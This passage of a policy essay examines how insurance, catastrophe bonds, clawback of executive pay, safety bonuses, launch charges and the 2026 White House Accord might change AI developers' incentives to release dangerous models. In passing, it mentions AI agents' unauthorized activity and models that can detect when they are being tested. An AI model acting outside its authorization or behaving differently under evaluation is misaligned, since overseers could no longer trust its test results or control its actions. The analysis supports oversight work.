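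*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce harm outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also charged too little to win customers, and encouraged box-checking or hiding information. Trout expects them to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the product's buyers, because the market already punishes sellers whose products fail their own customers.

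Trout favors a law requiring a few major AI developers to buy catastrophe-only insurance from one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. The law would forbid a developer to rely on a subsidiary that insures only that developer, because such a subsidiary would gain little by challenging its parent. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, though the company did not pay for the research.

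### What nuclear power did

The closest precedent is nuclear power. Since 1957, US law has required reactor owners to carry insurance and limited what they must pay for an accident. Owners now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar system for frontier AI. A developer would pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been, and its customers and suppliers would pay nothing. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance for that amount. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that compulsory insurance could correct this error. For example, owners who believe the chance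 of an accident is 1 percent expect liability for 1,000 of harm to cost them 10. An insurer who thinks the chance is 10 percent will charge them 100.

Nuclear insurers pool their money, so reactor owners can't shop around for a lenient insurer, and the pool's engineers inspect the plants. The owners also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the government's regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

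Sharing the cost of accidents gives companies a reason to watch each other, but it makes a careless company less careful. Suppose that if any of five AI developers has an accident that does 1,000 in harm, each must pay a fifth, and their owners put up the money beforehand. If one company releases a model that adds 20 to its own expected costs, its owners still gain 15 after that cost. The owners of the other four lose 20 each, or 80 together, so they would be willing to pay for inspectors with the power to stop the release. Unless the inspectors had that power, sharing the cost would not change the company's decision.

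The precedent is weaker for AI in some ways. Reactors change slowly, while a new AI model may have abilities that nobody has seen before. Operating a reactor also requires a license from a regulator that inspects it, so insurers can't take all the credit for the industry's record.

The cap is also a problem. Trout wanted it to be well above what a developer could pay by itself, but suggested that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. In the release example, however, society needs the owners to do less. And since $200 billion is about 13 percent of Anthropic's value at its listing, a cap at that level might lower the amount Anthropic could lose, unless the accident had already destroyed most of its value.

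### Losses that no insurer can pay

Trout suggests that the government could cover losses that private insurers can't, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. This would ensure that victims receive something, but a free guarantee would leave the limit on owners' losses unchanged. To change a developer's decision, the government would have to charge a fee for the guarantee based on how dangerous each release is.

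Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages for an uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a flaw is nine times as likely to cause a minor accident as a catastrophe that would do 9,000 units of harm. If courts added 1,000 units to the damages for each minor accident, the developer would expect to pay as much as if it could be made to pay for the catastrophe. Courts would have to estimate how close an accident came to something worse. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents usually happen before a disaster does, and if the developer has the money or insurance to pay the larger award.

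Nobody can collect payment after an extinction, so only payments made beforehand can change a developer's incentives. By the earlier estimate, a 0.01 percentage point increase in the risk of extinction costs Americans about $340 billion, or five years of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Charging a fee that large would in effect forbid the release, and a direct ban would be simpler. With either policy, someone has to decide whether the increase is 0.01 points or zero, and researchers disagree about that far more than insurers disagree about the risk of hurricanes.

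### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors put up money, usually for three to five years, and a trustee keeps it safe. If a disaster meets the contract's conditions, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back with high interest.

An AI developer could sell similar bonds to compensate the victims of an accident. The developer would pay investors for taking the risk, and the investors' money would go to the victims if an accident happened. Because that money would be set aside in advance, the victims would be paid even if the developer was bankrupt. The table shows what 350 of cover would cost for a year, assuming that investors care only about their average return, lose their whole investment after an accident and could earn no interest elsewhere.

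| Chance of an accident | Interest rate investors need | Developer's payment if there is no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 38.9 |
| 30% | 42.9% | 150 |

With a 10 percent chance of an accident, the developer has a 90 percent chance of paying 38.9. It therefore pays 35 on average, which again removes the owners' gain from the release.

If investors could trade the bonds, their price would also give the public a running estimate of the danger. Bondholders, unlike shareholders, get no share of the profits from a release, so bad news about safety would lower the price of their bonds. Investors who fear unpleasant surprises would accept less interest from a developer that told them more about its tests. But bond prices, like share prices, would give no warning of extinction.

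A bond that the developer has already sold has the same weakness as a flat premium. If the interest rate is fixed for three years, a reckless release in the second year costs the developer nothing extra until it needs to sell new bonds. To avoid this, the developer would have to sell a new bond for each major release or pay a rate that changed with the risk.

Choosing the trigger is harder, because developers who wrote their own could choose conditions that few accidents would meet. Investors would welcome this, since they lose money only when the bond pays out. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of doing at least $1 billion of damage and a 1 percent chance of doing at least $10 billion. A bond with the higher trigger would need an interest rate of about 1 percent instead of 11, which would make the model look safer than it was. A regulator would therefore need to set a common trigger.

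Whether a catastrophe bond pays out depends on how its terms define a catastrophe. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing because too few people died in other countries. AI accidents may be even harder to define in advance. Investors would probably depend on auditors to judge the risk of an accident, and if developers chose and paid the auditors, the ratings could be as unreliable as those of many mortgage securities before 2008. The market is also too small to cover a $200 billion liability, since all the catastrophe bonds in the world are worth tens of billions of dollars.

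### Holding back pay and taking it back

Liability and insurance change what a company loses, but rules on pay can also affect the people who make the company's decisions, as they do in banking. British banks have to pay part of a senior banker's bonus years after awarding it. They can cancel the unpaid part if the banker's decisions turn out badly, and can demand back money already paid (*clawback*). For senior managers, clawback has to remain possible for at least seven years.

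In October 2025, British regulators cut the period over which banks must defer bonuses for their most senior bankers from as long as eight years to four, and let banks begin paying after the first year. Two years earlier, they had abolished a limit on the size of bonuses. The limit had encouraged banks to raise salaries, which a bank cannot normally cancel after a bad decision.

Delaying a bonus is not enough to make a release unattractive. Suppose an executive earns a bonus of 5 for launching a model that has a 10 percent chance of an accident. If the company pays at once, the executive gets 5. If it waits and cancels the bonus after an accident, the executive gets 4.5 on average, which is still better than nothing. But if the executive would also have to return 50 of earlier pay after an accident, the average result is a loss of 0.5:

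0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.5 − 5 = −0.5

The threat of losing past earnings deters the executive, but it is much weaker if accidents are slow to emerge. If half of them came to light only after the clawback period had ended, the executive would expect to gain 2.25.

Canceling AI founders' unpaid shares after an accident would add little deterrence if the accident had already made the shares worthless. Making founders return money from past share sales could deter them more. In the earlier calculation, a founder who gives 80 percent of his shares to charity preferred releasing to waiting because he had $280 million in cash to fall back on. If an accident would force him to return that money, leaving him with nothing, he would wait.

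Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after Britain introduced its pay code. More of their chief executives also chose to leave. This is encouraging, but the code changed several features of pay at once, soon after a crisis that led to many other reforms.

The laboratory experiment in *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?* (2018) isolates the effect of pay better. Participants took less risk when their bonuses could be clawed back than when they simply received a share of the results. The difference largely disappeared when they had to meet a demanding target to earn any bonus, because caution then meant missing the target. An AI executive who believes that only the first company to launch will succeed faces a similar target.

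*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows theoretically that requiring a moderate delay in bank managers' pay can lead them to take more care, but that requiring a very long delay has the opposite effect. The bank has to offer more pay to make up for the delay, and may respond by rewarding careful risk management less.

Clawback also depends on someone willing to demand the money. After the false-accounts scandal, the board of Wells Fargo took back or canceled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay. The bank had survived, and the public was furious. A board might be less willing to take pay back from a founder who controls its votes. A clawback rule for AI developers would also need to cover harm to outsiders, since a release can hurt them badly without reducing the company's profits.

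### Bonuses for safety

Microsoft, which develops AI models, has tied part of its senior executives' pay to cybersecurity. In 2023, Chinese hackers used weaknesses in the company's systems to read the email of senior US officials, and a government review blamed avoidable mistakes by Microsoft. From July 2024, a third of the individual-performance portion of each senior executive's bonus depended on cybersecurity. The measure covers how well Microsoft protects its products and systems, not how dangerous its AI models are.

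In fiscal 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the company's security failures. The board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. But his total pay rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards, so the reduction was about 7 percent of what he received. A $10 million safety bonus would matter even less to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because a 0.05 percent rise in the company's share price would earn him as much.

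A safety bonus could matter more to managers with smaller stakes, but they might earn it without making anything safer. If the bonus depended on the number of incidents, managers would have a reason not to look for them. By that measure, OpenAI would have made its safety record look worse when it told more than 100 organizations about its agents' unauthorized activity. If the bonus depended on test scores, staff could choose easier tests or train a model to pass them, and some models can already detect when they are being tested.

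A company could reduce these problems by punishing concealment more heavily than accidents. If a manager loses 1 for reporting an incident, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be more than 5 for the manager to be better off reporting it. People outside the manager's team should also choose the tests, just as a teacher shouldn't write the exam that decides their own bonus.

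### Charges and caps in a race

In the earlier two-company game, both companies launch a dangerous model because neither can prevent the catastrophe by waiting. A charge for launching changes this, because a company can avoid the charge by waiting even when it can't avoid the danger. These are the average results if each company that launches must pay 50, for example as an insurance premium.

| | B waits | B launches |
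|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −20, B: 20 |
| A launches | A: 20, B: −20 | A: −25, B: −25 |

Each company now does better by waiting, whatever it expects the other to do. A charge between 20 and 45 would work only if the companies trusted each other.

Capping profits is less effective. Suppose a cap reduces the prize from 100 to 40. If B waits, A gets 20 by waiting and 16 by launching, so two companies that trust each other will wait. But if B launches, A loses 2 by launching and 20 by waiting, so A launches too. A lower cap reduces the reward for rushing but never makes it worthwhile to let a rival win. A cap also reduces the reward for a safe model as much as for a dangerous one, and does not become stricter when a release could harm more outsiders. A voluntary cap like OpenAI's also leaves rivals' prizes unchanged.

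Charges also need to cover every rival. If only A had to pay the 50, B would launch, and A would wait and lose 20. The charge would have taken away A's chance of the prize without making anyone safer. This is the strongest practical objection to national liability and insurance rules when some of the leading developers are abroad.

A common limit on speed addresses the race directly. In Gan's model of three racing labs, even a rule that could delay them all by at most 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Someone would have to enforce the limit, since a lab that secretly sped up while the others complied would be more likely to win. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. Gan distinguishes an agreement on research speed from one on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption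 from competition law would be harmless.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

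Gan argues that this will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by developing faster. If audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, each would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster development would cancel a quarter to a third of the benefit. Making the accord law would not change this, because each lab could still choose its own speed.

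Other critics reach a similar conclusion without a model. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies writes that nothing in the accord changes the signatories' commercial incentives. The official notes that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" adopt the controls, and that their only firm promise is to meet regularly about standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how far their own oversight extends. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that the text did not mention slowing down, which several of the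 signatories had supported weeks before.

Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended. This is compatible with Gan's argument, since an AI system can become more reliable while the race continues. Even in Gan's calculation, a fall from 75 to 54 percent would be a large benefit. Gan also acknowledges that the model behind this calculation does not measure how well audits work.

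Audits could do more than Gan's model allows if they correct a company's beliefs. In the release example, owners who thought the chance of an accident was 10 percent would decide not to release the model if an auditor showed them it was 40 percent. But if the auditor confirmed the 10 percent, the owners would still release it, even though society would lose. The companies have not promised to publish what their auditors find. An insurer that saw the reports could use them to set its premium, and the owners would then pay for the danger the auditor had confirmed.
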